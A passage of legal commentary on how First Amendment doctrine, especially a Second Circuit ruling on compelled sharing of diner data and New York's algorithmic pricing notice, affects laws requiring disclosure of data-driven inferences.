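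Unlike Bernal, Wesley was reviewing a final judgment on a full record, so the city had to prove its case.

### How a free speech claim protected diners

The city did not dispute on appeal that handing over customer records is speech, and the decision depends on that concession. Companies usually use this argument to defeat privacy laws, as the data firms did in *Sorrell*. In this case, it kept New York diners' home addresses from restaurants they had never agreed to hear from.

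Judge Selya's view in *Ayotte*, that data is a commodity like beef jerky, would probably have led to the opposite result. An order to share a commodity is ordinary business regulation, which needs only a reasonable basis, and supporting restaurants after the pandemic would easily provide one. If privacy advocates persuade courts to treat data as a product, they could therefore also make it easier for governments to require companies to share customer data.

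The ruling protected diners only indirectly. The right belonged to the apps, which may still use the data for their own advertising and may agree to share it. The court treated diners' privacy only as a sign that the law was badly designed. It preferred an opt-in because fewer transfers meant less compelled speech. In a law that restricts sales of data, the same reasoning favours the company, because an opt-out permits more sales and so restricts less speech. Trans Union made that argument for its marketing lists. *DoorDash* therefore gives people a defence against governments that demand their data, but little help against companies that choose to sell it.

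### New York's notice about prices

In May 2025, New York State passed a law requiring businesses to disclose when they set a price by running a customer's personal data through an algorithm. The notice must read, in capitals, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued in *National Retail Federation v. James* and claimed that the notice was misleading, according to Mass Market Retailers' *Court dismisses NRF challenge to algorithmic pricing disclosure*.

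Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit in October 2025, finding that the notice reasonably serves the state's interest in helping customers understand prices (Dabo, 2025, *Court rejects retailers' bid to block New York surveillance pricing law*). The retailers appealed to the Second Circuit, which later decided *DoorDash*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled on it.

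The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), which supports the retailers, told the court that Rakoff had used the wrong test and that the state had shown no public harm. WLF's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) describes the notice as "large and ominous". A shop that uses purchase records to give regular customers a discount could reasonably complain that the notice sounds like a warning.

*DoorDash* helps New York on one point, because a price is plainly part of what a shop offers. The retailers will have to focus on whether the required sentence is uncontroversial and whether it unduly burdens them, two questions *DoorDash* left open. Their case would be weaker if the state let shops add an explanation in their own words.

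The notice also doesn't have to disclose what a seller inferred about a customer. A pharmacy that inferred diabetes from a customer's purchases and raised the price of glucose tablets would have to say only that it had used personal data.

### Which disclosures about inference look safest?

Requiring a company to tell the affected person that it used an inference in a decision looks like the safest disclosure rule. The notice states a fact about the transaction, and the person can act on it. Colorado's replacement law takes this approach by making businesses explain adverse decisions. If a law prescribes the exact sentence, businesses can argue that it is misleading. A safer rule would require the business to say, in its own words, that it used an inference and what the inference was about.

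Requiring a company to publish a summary of the kinds of inferences it sells or uses is nearly as safe. The law could require a data broker to disclose that it sells estimates of income and pregnancy, and an AI developer to disclose whether it trains models on personal information, as AB 2013 already does. Judges who followed Bernal would apply intermediate scrutiny, so the legislature should collect evidence that consumers use the summaries. It could also let companies withhold trade secrets, as SB 53 does. Sokhansanj describes that exception as a safety valve.

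A right to see the inferences in one's own profile, like California's, is harder to classify. Under *DoorDash*, a conclusion that a customer has diabetes is a fact about the customer, not about the company's service, so *Zauderer* might not apply. The right would still have a good chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny. The company discloses the inferences only to the person they describe, and only on request, so the rule works like the opt-in that the Second Circuit preferred. The state also has a clear reason for the right, since people cannot dispute inferences they have never seen.

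Requirements to disclose error rates are less certain to survive. A state might require a company to publish how often its model mistakes women for men. That rate is a number, like a calorie count, but the company could object to the state's choice of test. The requirement would be much riskier if the company had to call the result "bias" or explain whether its inferences were harmful. The company would then be giving an opinion on a disputed subject in the state's terms, which was the fault in AB 587.

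The legally riskiest rule would require companies to give other businesses inferences about named people without those people's consent. For example, a state might require chatbot companies to share users' inferred interests with smaller competitors in order to weaken the largest firms. The companies would rely on *DoorDash* to challenge the law, and the state would need to make sharing opt-in for users to have a realistic chance of defending it.
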